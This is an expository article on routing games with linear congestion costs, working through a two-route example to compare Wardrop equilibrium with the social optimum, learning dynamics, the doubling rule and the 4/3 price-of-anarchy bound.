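# Linear congestion costs in routing games: equilibrium, social optimum and side payments

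## A routing game with constant costs and with linear costs

A routing game is a mathematical model in which many users each choose a route from a starting point to a destination, and the cost of a route can depend on how many others choose it. Economists and traffic engineers developed it to study congested roads, and computer scientists later took it up. The cost is usually travel time, though Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, also counted money, accident risk and the nuisance of driving in heavy traffic. Users each try to minimize their own cost without central direction, so the resulting division of traffic may not minimize their total cost. Much of the theory concerns how far this division is from the one that does, and whether payments can make the two match.

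The answers depend on how a route's cost changes with traffic. In the simplest version, the cost is constant, so a route takes ten minutes whether one driver uses it or a million do. In the next simplest, the cost is linear, so each additional unit of traffic adds the same delay. The linear version is still easy to solve by hand, but it behaves quite differently from the constant one.

### Two routes

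Two routes are enough to show the difference. Call them L, for low cost, and H, for high cost, the labels that Li, Courcoubetis and Duan (2016), in *Dynamic routing for social information sharing*, use for a game of this shape. All users start at the same place, want to reach the same destination and must take one route or the other. Count the total traffic as 1 and write x for the share of users on H, which leaves 1 − x on L. The costs are then

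cost of H = c_H + b_H·x

cost of L = c_L + b_L·(1 − x)

The fixed part c is the cost of travelling on an empty route. The slope b is how much that cost would rise if the route went from empty to carrying everyone. The literature often calls such costs "affine", because a strictly linear function has no fixed part. On real roads, the cost tends to curve upwards as traffic grows. Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, quote the U.S. Bureau of Public Roads formula, in which delay grows with a power of the traffic; a straight line is the case where that power is 1.

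Suppose L takes 15 minutes times the share of users on it, and H takes 10 minutes plus 15 minutes times the share on it. The fixed-cost gap between the routes, Δc = c_H − c_L, is then 10 minutes. Setting L's fixed cost to zero loses no generality, because users' choices depend only on the difference in cost between the routes.

The total of 1 stands for a very large crowd, or "unit mass", of users. Each vehicle "controls a negligible fraction of the total traffic", as *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) puts it, and game theorists call such a game non-atomic. Beckmann and McGuire also assumed that road users take traffic conditions as given, except for a large trucking company near its own terminals, or the armed forces. A company that sends out two hundred trucks notices when they slow each other down.

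### Equilibrium and social optimum

An equilibrium is a split in which no user can lower their own cost by changing route. If people are using both of two routes, the routes must cost the same, or those on the more expensive one would switch. If everyone is on one route, the other must cost at least as much. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) gives the standard general definition, called a Wardrop equilibrium, in which every path that carries traffic costs no more than any other path.

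Beckmann and McGuire explained the idea with a single road. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour use it, and at that flow they travel at 30 miles an hour. If 700 drivers would find the road worth taking at that speed, more cars arrive and the speed falls. Only if exactly 600 would choose the road at 30 miles an hour can the flow and speed persist.

The social optimum is the split that minimises the total cost to all users, which is the sum over routes of the traffic on each route times its cost. Because the total traffic is 1, this sum is also the average cost per user. A minute counts the same whoever loses it, so at the optimum some users may have longer journeys than others and would have a reason to switch. The social optimum therefore need not be the same as the equilibrium.

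### The constant-cost benchmark

Set both slopes to zero. L now costs 0 minutes and H costs 10, however many people are on them.

Everyone takes L, because a user on H could save 10 minutes by switching, whatever the others do. So x = 0 is the only equilibrium. It is also the social optimum, since the total cost, 10x minutes, is smallest when x is zero. No toll, subsidy or transfer between users can improve on that, and a payment large enough to draw people onto H would waste 10 minutes per person who switched.

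With constant costs, no user's choice affects anyone else's cost. The total cost is the sum of the users' individual costs, so when each user minimizes their own cost, the total is minimized too. This holds for any gap between the routes' costs and any number of routes. When the gap is zero, users have no reason to prefer either route, so every split is an equilibrium with the same total cost.

When constant travel costs are the only consideration, selfish choice gives the best result. It may not if users on one route also benefit users on the other, as in the case Li and colleagues study, where travellers share information they pick up on the way.

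### What changes when costs are linear

Now switch the slopes back on, at 15 minutes each.

| Share on H (x) | L, constant | H, constant | L, linear | H, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 25 |

*Minutes per user in the example.*

The constant-cost answer no longer holds, as the first row shows. When everyone is on L, that route takes 15 minutes and the empty H takes 10, so some users will switch to H. The quicker route now depends on which routes the other users choose.

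The less visible change is that users now delay each other. If the example has 1,000 people, each person on a route adds 15/1,000 of a minute, or 0.9 seconds, to the journey of everyone else on it. When all 1,000 take L, each traveller spends 15 minutes on the road and delays the other 999 by 0.9 seconds each, about 15 minutes in total.

In general, the total delay that one user imposes on the rest is the slope of the route times the traffic on it. This total doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. With a million users, each one adds only 0.0009 seconds to anybody's journey, but a thousand times as many people bear it, so the total is still 15 minutes. The non-atomic assumption can therefore treat one user's effect on any other user as negligible, even though these effects add up to a real delay.

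Users leave this cost out of their decision. Salant and Seegert (2015) note in *Private Access Fees and Congestion* that a motorist who picks the congestible road disregards the effect of that choice on other motorists' commutes. The user correctly sees that the journey takes 15 minutes and that their own presence hardly changes it. The delay they cause falls on other people, and they are not charged for it.

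The second row of the table shows the harm. With 800 people on L at 12 minutes and 200 on H at 13, nobody on L wants to move, since moving would cost them a minute. Suppose one of them moves anyway:

- The mover loses about 1 minute.
- The 799 people still on L gain 0.9 seconds each, about 12 minutes in all.
- The 200 people already on H lose 0.9 seconds each, 3 minutes in all.

The group is about 8 minutes better off. Without intervention, people move the other way, from H to L, because each can save a minute by switching. This raises the group's total time. With constant costs, the second and third entries would both be zero, and the total would change only by the mover's own loss.

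Users who ignore the delay they cause can still split efficiently between routes. If the two routes were identical, users would divide evenly between them, which is also what a planner would choose, as Salant and Seegert point out for two identical congested roads. Each user would cause the same delay on either route, so ignoring it would not affect which route they choose. In the example, the 10-minute gap keeps L busier than H, so a user on L delays others more than a user on H does.

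### Origins

The two-road model appears in the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), and *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) mentions an earlier treatment by Kohl in 1841. Pigou imagined carts on two roads between the same points. Left to themselves, drivers would spread out until the "trouble" of driving was equal on both, but shifting a few carts might greatly ease one road while hardly burdening the other, and a well-chosen tax could bring about that shift. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou used the carts to illustrate a claim about industries with rising costs, in a passage that assumed nobody was imposing costs on others. Most later authors have taken the passage for a theory of congestion charging, which it resembles. Pigou's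 claim was wrong, and he dropped the example from the second edition after the economist Frank Knight reworked it in 1924 with trucks and two roads, one broad but badly surfaced that never slows down, and one good but narrow that does.

Knight's pairing of a constant-cost road with a congested one is still the textbook case. *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* (2014) uses the name "Pigou's example" for a route with a constant cost of 1 next to a route whose cost is proportional to its traffic. This game is simpler than one where both routes' costs rise with traffic, in that people who leave the congested road slow nobody down on the other.

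The traffic researcher John Wardrop defined the equilibrium in 1952, along with the contrasting criterion that the average journey time be as short as possible. His definition required used routes to be strictly quicker than unused ones. The modern form, as in *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), requires only that they be no slower, which allows for ties. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) developed the theory mathematically in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a RAND Corporation report that Yale University Press published as a book in 1956. They showed that the equilibrium of a whole road network is the solution of a single minimisation problem, and they set up a parallel problem for the cost-minimising flows. According to Boyce and colleagues, they proposed no method for computing the solutions because they judged the computers of the day too primitive.

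### When constant costs are a fair assumption

Some recent authors still choose constant costs for good reason. Li and colleagues model the users of an app through which people collect and share information as they travel. Their example is Gigwalk, a platform that pays people for small jobs on location. They assume that distance, road surface and the usual level of congestion fix the cost of each route, and that the app's users cannot change it because they are a small fraction of everyone who travels.

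The non-atomic assumption makes each player small compared with all the players, but Li and colleagues also need all the players together to be small compared with the traffic. Suppose 1,000 members of an app travel among 100,000 people, and a trip on L takes 15 minutes longer when all 100,000 use it. If every member moved from L to H at once, L would become 9 seconds quicker, which can safely be ignored when the two routes differ by 10 minutes. Other people cause almost all of the congestion, so for the members it is part of the fixed cost.

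The assumption works for predicting what the members will do and for calculating their total cost, but not for calculating the total cost to everyone on the road. If 80,000 other travellers are on L, a member who joins them delays them by 12 minutes in total, as any other driver would. Fellow members bear at most 9 seconds of that delay, so a planner who cares only about members can ignore it, but a city government could not.

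The assumption of fixed costs also fails as the app grows. If the members were 40 per cent of the traffic, their moving together would change the time on L by 6 minutes. Li and colleagues accept this in a footnote, saying they would let costs depend on traffic once their users stop being a small fraction of it. They also say that a non-linear congestion term on each path would complicate the analysis without changing the qualitative properties of their equilibrium results. That is plausible if the term is weak enough, but it cannot hold for every strength of congestion. One of those results is that everyone takes the lower-cost route without incentives, but this is false when the slope is 15 minutes and the gap is 10.

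## Where users settle when costs are linear

In the linear example, users who all start on L have a reason to move to H until the two routes take equally long. Setting the costs equal,

c_H + b_H·x = c_L + b_L·(1 − x)

and solving for x gives the share of users on H at equilibrium:

x = (c_L + b_L − c_H) / (b_H + b_L)

In the example, the share of users on H is (0 + 15 − 10) / (15 + 15), or 1/6. The five-sixths of users on L travel for 15 × 5/6 = 12.5 minutes, and the sixth on H travel for 10 + 15/6 = 12.5 minutes.

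The formula holds only while it gives a number between 0 and 1. Since its numerator equals b_L − Δc, there are three cases:

- If Δc is at least b_L, everyone takes L. Even with the whole crowd on it, L costs no more than an empty H.
- If Δc is at most −b_H, everyone takes H, for the same reason with the routes reversed.
- If Δc lies between these values, both routes carry traffic and the formula gives the split.

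H would have to be 15 minutes longer than L on empty roads before nobody used it.

With constant costs both slopes are zero, and both routes carry traffic only at Δc = 0. Everyone takes H if it is a minute quicker than L, and nobody does if it is a minute slower. When both slopes are 15, the same change moves the share on H from 8/15 to 7/15. Each one-minute change in the gap moves one user in thirty, so cutting the gap from 10 minutes to 9 raises the share on H from 1/6 to 1/5.

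That cut also shortens everyone's journey. With a fifth of users on H, both routes take 12 minutes, so the four-fifths who stay on L save half a minute because of an improvement to a road they don't use. With constant costs, taking a minute off H would help no one, because H would still be slower and no one would use it.

### Beckmann's minimisation problem

In a real network, routes share roads, and it isn't obvious in advance which routes carry traffic and so which costs to set equal. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten avoid this difficulty by solving a minimisation problem. For each road, they take the area under its cost curve from zero up to the traffic it carries, then find the traffic pattern that minimises the sum of these areas over all roads.

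One way to picture the sum is to let users join the roads one at a time, each writing down the cost at the moment of joining. In the example the total of these notes is

10x + 7.5x² + 7.5(1 − x)² = 15x² − 5x + 7.5

The slope of this expression is 30x − 5, which is the cost of H minus the cost of L. When H costs less than L, the slope is negative, so a user who switches to H lowers the sum. The sum is smallest where the slope is zero, at x = 1/6.

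This sum includes all of the fixed part of users' total travel time but only half of the congestion part, because it records each user's time on arrival, before later arrivals increase it. Minimising the sum therefore need not minimise total travel time. With constant costs there is no congestion part, so the two are equal.

The minimisation problem also shows that an equilibrium always exists. Demand is fixed and traffic cannot be negative, so the possible traffic patterns form a closed and bounded set, on which a continuous function has a minimum. Shifting a little traffic from one route to another changes the sum in proportion to the difference between their costs. At the minimum no such shift can lower the sum, so no user can gain by switching.

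Two equilibria of the same network must also give every road the same cost. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, recall a short proof. Because costs never fall as traffic rises, each road's area is a convex function of its traffic (its graph never bends downwards). If two patterns both minimise the sum of these areas, the sum must be constant along the straight line between them. Each road's area must then change at a steady rate along the line, so each road's cost is the same throughout.

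If every road's cost rises with its traffic, a road's cost determines its traffic, so the traffic on each road is unique too. But users may divide among whole routes in more than one way. For example, if a journey has two stages with two identical roads at each, half of the users take each road. Those who went left at the first stage can go left or right at the second, as long as each road still carries half of the users.

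### When demand grows

Now let total demand be d instead of 1. If everyone takes L, the trip takes 15d minutes. H takes 10 minutes when empty, so it stays empty until d reaches 2/3. After that, additional users split equally between the two routes because their slopes are the same, and the equilibrium cost rises by 7.5 minutes per unit of demand instead of 15.

| Demand | Traffic on L | Traffic on H | Minutes per user |
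|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 20 |

*Equilibrium in the example at four levels of demand.*

With constant costs H would stay empty at any demand.

Slopes combine like electrical resistances, so two parallel routes of slope 15 act like one route of slope 7.5. In *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand*, Klimm and Warode (2018) adapted a method for calculating currents in circuits into an algorithm that follows a network's equilibrium as demand rises from zero. The algorithm handles costs made up of several straight pieces, which can approximate any continuous cost curve as closely as one likes.

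A demand level at which the set of cheapest routes changes, such as 2/3, is a break point. Between break points, equilibrium traffic and costs change linearly with demand. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, by Roberto Cominetti, Valerio Dose and Marco Scarsini, proves this for any network with one origin, one destination and linear costs. If the same roads lie on cheapest routes at two levels of demand, they do so at every level in between. At a level in between, one can take a weighted average of the two equilibria. Because costs are linear, they average with the same weights, so the cheapest routes remain the cheapest. Each set of roads therefore corresponds to a single range of demand, and since a network has finitely many sets of roads, it has finitely many break points. With curved costs, the same set can return at a higher demand, and there can be infinitely many break points.

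The number of break points is finite but can be very large. When a network consists only of pieces joined end to end or side by side, roads that have come into use stay in use as demand grows, so there are never more break points than roads. But the three authors also built a nested network. They start with one road, then add a congested road at each end and two bypasses of constant cost, each of which skips the old network and one of the new roads. As demand rises, traffic first fills the inner network. Once that is slow enough, users start taking the bypasses, and the inner network empties, passing through its earlier stages in reverse. If the inner network had m stages, the larger one has 2m + 1. Repeating the construction gives 7 stages with five routes and 2,047 with twenty-one.

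With five routes, the innermost route is the only one in use at low demand. It is empty between demands of 2 and 8, carries traffic again between 8 and 14, and is empty at all higher demands. Between 8 and 9, extra travellers do not raise the equilibrium cost. Klimm and Warode found that their algorithm's output can likewise be exponentially long, so no method of listing all the equilibria could avoid this exponential length.

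Real networks have many origins and destinations, and demand between them need not grow in step. *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2023) follows the equilibrium along a single path through the possible demands, such as one where all of them grow in proportion. Wang and colleagues considered all combinations of demands. They proved that with linear costs, the space of possible demands divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the equilibrium costs are linear in the demands. They also tested a standard network based on the city of Sioux Falls, with 76 road links and 528 pairs of origins and destinations, and found 247 break points when they scaled all the demands up together with linear costs.

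The smallest example, taken from earlier work by Fisk, has three towns. The roads from A to B and from B to C each cost as much as the traffic on them, and a direct road from A to C costs 90 plus its traffic. Only people going from A to C have a choice. They start using the direct road when the traffic going only from A to B, plus the traffic going only from B to C, plus twice their own number exceeds 90. While they are using both routes, one more unit of traffic going only from A to B moves a third of a unit from the route through B to the direct road, which makes the journey from B to C quicker.

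### Do users get there?

That an equilibrium exists doesn't show that users would reach it.

Suppose everyone takes whichever route was quicker the day before, and all of them start on L. L takes 15 minutes and H would have taken 10, so the next day everyone takes H, which now takes 25 minutes, while L is empty and would have taken no time. On the third day everyone is back on L. This alternation continues indefinitely, and journeys average 20 minutes, against 12.5 at equilibrium. If travel times were constant, everyone would move to the quicker route overnight and stay there, because it would be just as quick when they arrived.

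Users react to a difference in cost that their own switching removes. Suppose instead that each day only one user in sixty switches to the quicker route for every minute of difference. If everyone starts on L, the share on H goes from 0 to 1/12 to 1/8, and its distance from 1/6 halves every day. If one user in fifteen switches for every minute of difference, the share alternates between 0 and 1/3 indefinitely. The average share on H is then exactly 1/6, as at equilibrium, but the average journey takes 13.3 minutes. In general, this rule converges if the fraction switching per minute of difference is below 2/(b_H + b_L), so steeper costs require a smaller fraction.

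Convergence to equilibrium can be guaranteed for whole networks when users adjust gradually enough to treat the process as continuous. Beckmann's sum falls whenever a few users move to a lower-cost route, and it can't fall for ever. *Balancing Traffic in Networks* (2009) cites a 2001 result of Sandholm's that traffic converges to equilibrium if it tends to move towards lower-cost routes and comes to rest only at equilibria. The replicator rule, a standard model of imitation, can violate the second condition. Under this rule, a route gains users in proportion to how many it already has and how far its cost is below average. If everyone is on L, there is nobody on H to imitate, so users stay on L even though it is slower. *Balancing Traffic in Networks* contains a proof that the replicator rule converges as long as every route has some users at the start.

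Users who adjust their routes once a day can also converge to equilibrium under suitable learning rules. A rule's regret is the total cost its users have incurred minus what they would have incurred by taking the best single route every day. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) shows that if regret per day shrinks towards zero, the split averaged over time converges to equilibrium. Its result for the daily split also requires the rules to approximate the replicator.

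A further problem is that users may not want to adjust gradually. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) examines Fischer and Vöcking's rule for computers that choose network paths using out-of-date measurements. A computer that learns of a lower-cost path switches to it with a probability proportional to the apparent saving. The traffic settles if switching is slow, but keeps oscillating if it is fast. When everyone else switches slowly, however, a lower-cost path will stay that way for a while, so each computer does best to switch at once. If they all do so, the traffic oscillates again. So although the slow rule leads to an equilibrium of the routing game, following it is not an equilibrium among users who can choose their rule.

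### Learning rules that turn chaotic

How fast users can react and still settle depends on how many there are. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies two routes with linear costs under a widely used learning rule called multiplicative weights. Each route has a weight, and users choose routes in proportion to the weights. After each day they multiply each route's weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its cost that day, so the costlier route loses users. The learning rate ε measures how strongly they react.

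Let b be the equilibrium share on one of the routes and let a be ln(1/(1 − ε)) times the demand times the sum of the two slopes. The equilibrium is stable when a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), meaning that users return to it after a small disturbance. When a is above that limit, they move away from it. The analysis also holds for costs with a fixed part, as in the running example, where b is 1/6 and the limit on a is 14.4. If each minute takes 10 per cent off a route's weight, a is about 3.2 and the split settles steadily at 1/6. If demand grows while users react to each minute as before, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a demand of about 2.7, because more people respond to any difference in cost and together they overshoot.

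Beyond the limit, the outcome depends on whether the routes are alike. If the equilibrium is an even split, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle in which the busy and quiet routes swap each day. As demand grows, the cycle approaches one in which everybody takes the same route and switches to the other the next day. The average cost then approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible for two identical routes. In the games Chotibut and colleagues analyse, costs have no fixed part and the equilibrium is also optimal, so all the excess cost comes from users failing to settle.

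If the equilibrium split is uneven, the two-day cycle can give way to a four-day one and then to chaos. Chotibut and colleagues proved that, for any uneven split, a large enough value of a produces a three-day cycle. Such a cycle is known to imply cycles of every length and Li–Yorke chaos. In Li–Yorke chaos, there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart again.

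Their theorem holds the equilibrium share fixed while a grows. This fits the example if demand stays at 1 and users react more strongly. It fits less well if demand rises, because the equilibrium share on H then moves towards one half. In that case the equilibrium certainly loses stability, but the theorem doesn't show whether chaos follows.

Even when the daily split swings widely, each route's share averaged over time converges exactly to its equilibrium value. Each day the logarithm of the odds on a route changes by −a(x − b), where x is that day's share and b is the equilibrium share. These odds provably stay within fixed limits, so the daily changes average out to zero over time and the average of x converges to b. A traffic engineer who looked only at monthly averages would think the road was in equilibrium, but the swings still raise average total cost, which increases with the variance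 of the split. In the example, it is 12.5 minutes plus 30 times the variance.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, found that the instability seen with multiplicative weights also occurs for a broad family of rules in which users minimise their accumulated past cost plus a penalty that discourages extreme splits. They also found games in which a stable equilibrium coexists with chaos. Users who start near the equilibrium return to it, while others who start further away never settle, so chaos is possible even when small disturbances die out.

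A designer who controls the learning rule can lower the learning rate as demand grows. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) derives how low it must be for two identical routes whose cost equals their traffic. If ε is the learning rate, the equilibrium is stable only if demand times ln(1/(1 − ε)) is below 4, and convergence is fastest at 2. Users would therefore have to roughly halve how strongly they react each time demand doubled. Piliouras and colleagues object that independent users don't know the total demand and have no reason to coordinate on such a change. Bielawski and colleagues add that experiments on learning in games have found people reacting much more strongly than the convergence guarantees allow, and that longer delays should make drivers more inclined to switch.

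These are good reasons to doubt that convergence is automatic, but the models' assumptions somewhat favour instability. Everyone sees the cost of both routes and reconsiders every day. If only a tenth of drivers reconsidered on any given day, the overshoot would be about a tenth as large. Differences between users are not enough by themselves to ensure convergence, since *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) cites work in which complex behaviour persists when users learn at different rates. Forgetting may help more. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) finds, in the words of its subtitle, that "memory loss can prevent chaos". A weak response to cost may also help. *On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games* (2018) cites a result for drivers who favour the route that has seemed quicker but don't always take it. If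 their preference is weak enough, they settle at the same point from any start, though it is the equilibrium of a slightly altered game and not the original.

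## The best split and how far the equilibrium falls short of it

At equilibrium in the example, a sixth of users take H, the rest take L, and everyone travels for 12.5 minutes. A planner who assigned the routes could cut the average travel time to 11.67 minutes by sending twice as many users down H.

To find this split, the planner adds the delay that each user causes, which is b·y minutes on a route carrying y units of traffic, to that user's own time of c + b·y. The sum is the route's marginal social cost:

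c + 2b·y

The slope counts twice, but the fixed part counts only once, because nobody else bears it. If two routes in use had different marginal social costs, moving a few users from the higher to the lower would reduce the total. The best split therefore makes them equal:

c_H + 2b_H·x = c_L + 2b_L·(1 − x)

Solving for x gives the optimal share on H:

x = (2b_L − Δc) / (2(b_H + b_L))

In the example, the best share of users on H is (30 − 10)/60, or 1/3. L then takes 10 minutes and H takes 15, so the average is 11.67 minutes, which is 0.83 minutes less than at equilibrium. One more user on either route would add 20 minutes to the total.

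In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) follow Beckmann and colleagues in describing the optimum as the equilibrium of a different game, in which users choose routes by each road's marginal social cost and not just their own travel time.

Under the best split, the two-thirds of users on L each save 2.5 minutes compared with the equilibrium, and the third on H each lose 2.5. Anyone on H could save 5 minutes by switching to L, so a toll would have to offset that difference. Whenever the optimum uses both routes, H takes longer than L by exactly half the fixed-cost gap. Marginal social cost counts congestion twice and is equal on the two routes at the optimum, so the difference in the congestion that users experience offsets only half the gap.

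### What the loss depends on

The equilibrium share on H is (b_L − Δc)/(b_H + b_L), so the optimum has Δc/(2(b_H + b_L)) more users there. Total cost is a quadratic function of x whose x² term has the coefficient b_H + b_L. Missing the best split by some distance therefore costs b_H + b_L times the square of that distance:

loss = Δc² / (4(b_H + b_L))

With the example's numbers this is 100/120, or 0.83 minutes.

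When the fixed parts are equal, the loss is zero whatever the slopes of the two routes, because a split that equalises users' own costs also equalises the marginal social costs.

The formula applies only while both routes carry traffic at equilibrium, so Δc must lie between −b_H and b_L. If the slopes shrink towards zero while Δc stays fixed and nonzero, Δc eventually falls outside this range, so the formula does not contradict the constant-cost case. If Δc is between b_L and 2b_L, everyone takes L although the best split still uses H, and the loss is (2b_L − Δc)²/(4(b_H + b_L)). Above 2b_L the best split also leaves H empty, and the loss is zero.

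| Slope of both routes | Minutes at equilibrium | Minutes at optimum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 11.67 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 20 | 19.58 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 55 | 54.88 | 0.13 |

*Average minutes per user when the fixed-cost gap is 10 minutes.*

The loss is largest when the slope equals the gap. L with everyone on it then costs the same as an empty H, so nobody has a reason to leave, although the best split puts a quarter of them on H. With gentler slopes, there is less congestion to relieve. With much steeper slopes, the equilibrium is already almost even. At a slope of 100, 45 per cent take H at equilibrium, and the best share is 47.5 per cent.

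The loss follows the same pattern as the gap changes. With both slopes at 15, it grows from zero at no gap to 1.88 minutes at a gap of 15, then shrinks back to zero at a gap of 30.

### The doubling rule

With linear costs, the optimal traffic at any demand is half the equilibrium traffic at twice that demand. In the example, the equilibrium at demand 2 puts 4/3 on L and 2/3 on H. Halving both gives 2/3 and 1/3, the best split at demand 1.

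The proof takes a few lines and works for any network. Take the equilibrium at demand 2d and halve the traffic on every road. A road that carried f now carries f/2, and its marginal social cost is

c + 2b·(f/2) = c + b·f

When the equilibrium traffic on every road is halved, each road's marginal social cost equals the cost to each of its users before the halving. Those users were all on lowest-cost routes, so the halved traffic is all on routes with the lowest marginal social cost, and no small shift of traffic can reduce the total cost. Because total cost is a convex function of traffic, the halved pattern is the best one for that amount of traffic.

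Roughgarden and Tardos prove the rule for networks with many origins and destinations, where all the demands must double together. Anyone who can compute equilibria can therefore compute optima too. The rule also implies that a planner starts using a slow road at half the demand at which users would. In the example, users start taking H when demand reaches 2/3, while the planner would start sending people there at 1/3.

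Similarly, each break point of the optimum has an equilibrium break point at twice the demand. Wang and colleagues checked this on the Sioux Falls network, where it held exactly for all 247 break points of the optimum. A similar rule holds for some curved costs. If every road has cost c + b·y⁴, the factor is the fourth root of 5, about 1.5.

When no road has a fixed part, equilibrium traffic scales up with demand, so the equilibrium at demand d is half the equilibrium at 2d. With linear costs, half the equilibrium at 2d is the optimum at d, so the equilibrium is optimal on any network. Roughgarden and Tardos trace this result to work by Dafermos and Sparrow in 1969. Selfish choice loses time with linear costs only because users count the fixed parts in full but congestion at only half its social cost.

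### Pigou's network

In Pigou's network, one route always costs 1 and the other costs the share of users on it. The congestible route never costs more than 1, so at equilibrium everybody takes it and pays 1. The best split equalises the marginal social costs, which are 1 on the constant route and twice the share on the other, so half the users take each route. The average cost is then

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

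The equilibrium costs 4/3 as much as the optimum. The cost to the people whom the planner moves is still 1, while the cost to those who stay falls to 1/2. So this improvement, unlike the one in the running example, makes nobody worse off. But users don't make this change on their own, because those who leave the congestible route gain nothing by it.

The price of anarchy is the worst such ratio over a class of games. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the measure in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001, according to *When is selfish routing bad?*. Some authors also use the name for the ratio in a single network.

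In the two-route game with L's fixed part at zero, the ratio is highest when the gap equals L's slope, and it is then

4(b_H + b_L) / (4b_H + 3b_L)

Whatever the demand and the gap, the total cost at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the total cost at the best split if H has no slope, and at most 8/7 if the slopes are equal, as in the running example. The limit is higher when H has no slope because people who move to H then delay nobody there, so the planner gains more from moving them.

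### Why 4/3 is the worst case

In any network with linear costs, the ratio of total cost at equilibrium to total cost at the best split is at most what it is in Pigou's network, however many roads, origins and destinations there are. Roughgarden and Tardos proved this in a paper that first appeared in 2000. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) gives a much shorter proof.

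Let f be the equilibrium traffic on each road, and let g be the traffic under any other pattern that serves the same demand. Imagine freezing every road's cost at its equilibrium level, c + b·f. Every user is already on a cheapest route at these frozen costs, so no other pattern can have a lower frozen total. Summing over all roads,

Σ (c + b·f)·f ≤ Σ (c + b·f)·g

The left side is the actual total cost at equilibrium, which we can call E. The right side is the total for the other pattern at the wrong costs, since its roads would really cost c + b·g. Splitting it into the true total G and a correction gives

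E ≤ G + Σ b·(f − g)·g

The correction is the time that the frozen costs overstate. On any road, (f − g)·g is at most f²/4, because the difference between them is (f/2 − g)², which can't be negative. So the correction is at most a quarter of Σ b·f². That sum is the congestion part of the equilibrium total, so it cannot exceed E. Therefore

E ≤ G + E/4

and E is at most 4/3 of G. Since G was the total for any pattern, this includes the best one.

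By these inequalities, the correction reaches its limit only if the optimum puts exactly half the equilibrium traffic on every road with a slope, and the sum reaches E only if the roads used at equilibrium have no fixed part. Pigou's network meets both conditions. In the running example, the correction is 0.83 minutes against a limit of 3.13, because the extra traffic on H cancels part of the relief on L and because H has a fixed part.

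Roughgarden and Tardos's original proof uses the doubling rule. Halving the equilibrium traffic everywhere gives the best way to serve half the demand. This costs at least a quarter of E, because the fixed part of the total halves and the congestion part falls to a quarter. Each user added after that raises the total by at least the marginal social cost at half the equilibrium traffic, which equals the equilibrium cost per user by the doubling rule. Serving the other half of the demand therefore adds at least E/2, so any pattern that serves the full demand costs at least three-quarters of E.

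Braess's network, where adding a road slows everyone down, also reaches the 4/3 bound. The bound assumes that each user controls a negligible share of the traffic. With finitely many users who each control a noticeable share, the ratio can be as high as 5/2 under linear costs.

The 4/3 bound also assumes that a road can always take one more car. Correa and colleagues studied roads with hard capacities and found linear networks with arbitrarily bad equilibria. In one, half the users take a route that fills two congestible roads. Every other reasonable route needs one of those roads, so the remaining users must take a route whose cost M can be arbitrarily large. The same network also has an optimal equilibrium, and Correa and colleagues proved that the best equilibrium of any linear network with capacities is still within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum.

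### Costs that are not linear

The figure of 4/3 depends on costs being linear. Suppose the cost of the congestible route in Pigou's network is instead the share of users on it raised to a power p. Everyone still takes that route at equilibrium and has a cost of 1.

| Power p | Share the optimum leaves on the congestible route | Average cost at optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
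| 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 18.3 |

*Pigou's network when the congestible route's cost is a power of its traffic; the equilibrium cost is always 1.*

When p is 100, the route's cost is close to zero until the route is nearly full. Moving fewer than 5 per cent of users off it would almost eliminate the cost for everyone else, but the users who moved would gain nothing. As p grows, the optimum's cost approaches zero and the ratio rises without limit, so no bound holds for all cost functions. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, notes that the ratio is also unbounded when a road's cost approaches infinity as its traffic nears capacity.

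For polynomials of a given degree, however, the ratio is bounded, and the table lists the bounds for degrees 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. Two parallel routes are enough to reach these bounds, so adding more roads cannot make the worst case worse. The Bureau of Public Roads formula has degree 4, so the bound for ordinary traffic models is 2.15, compared with 1.33 for linear costs.

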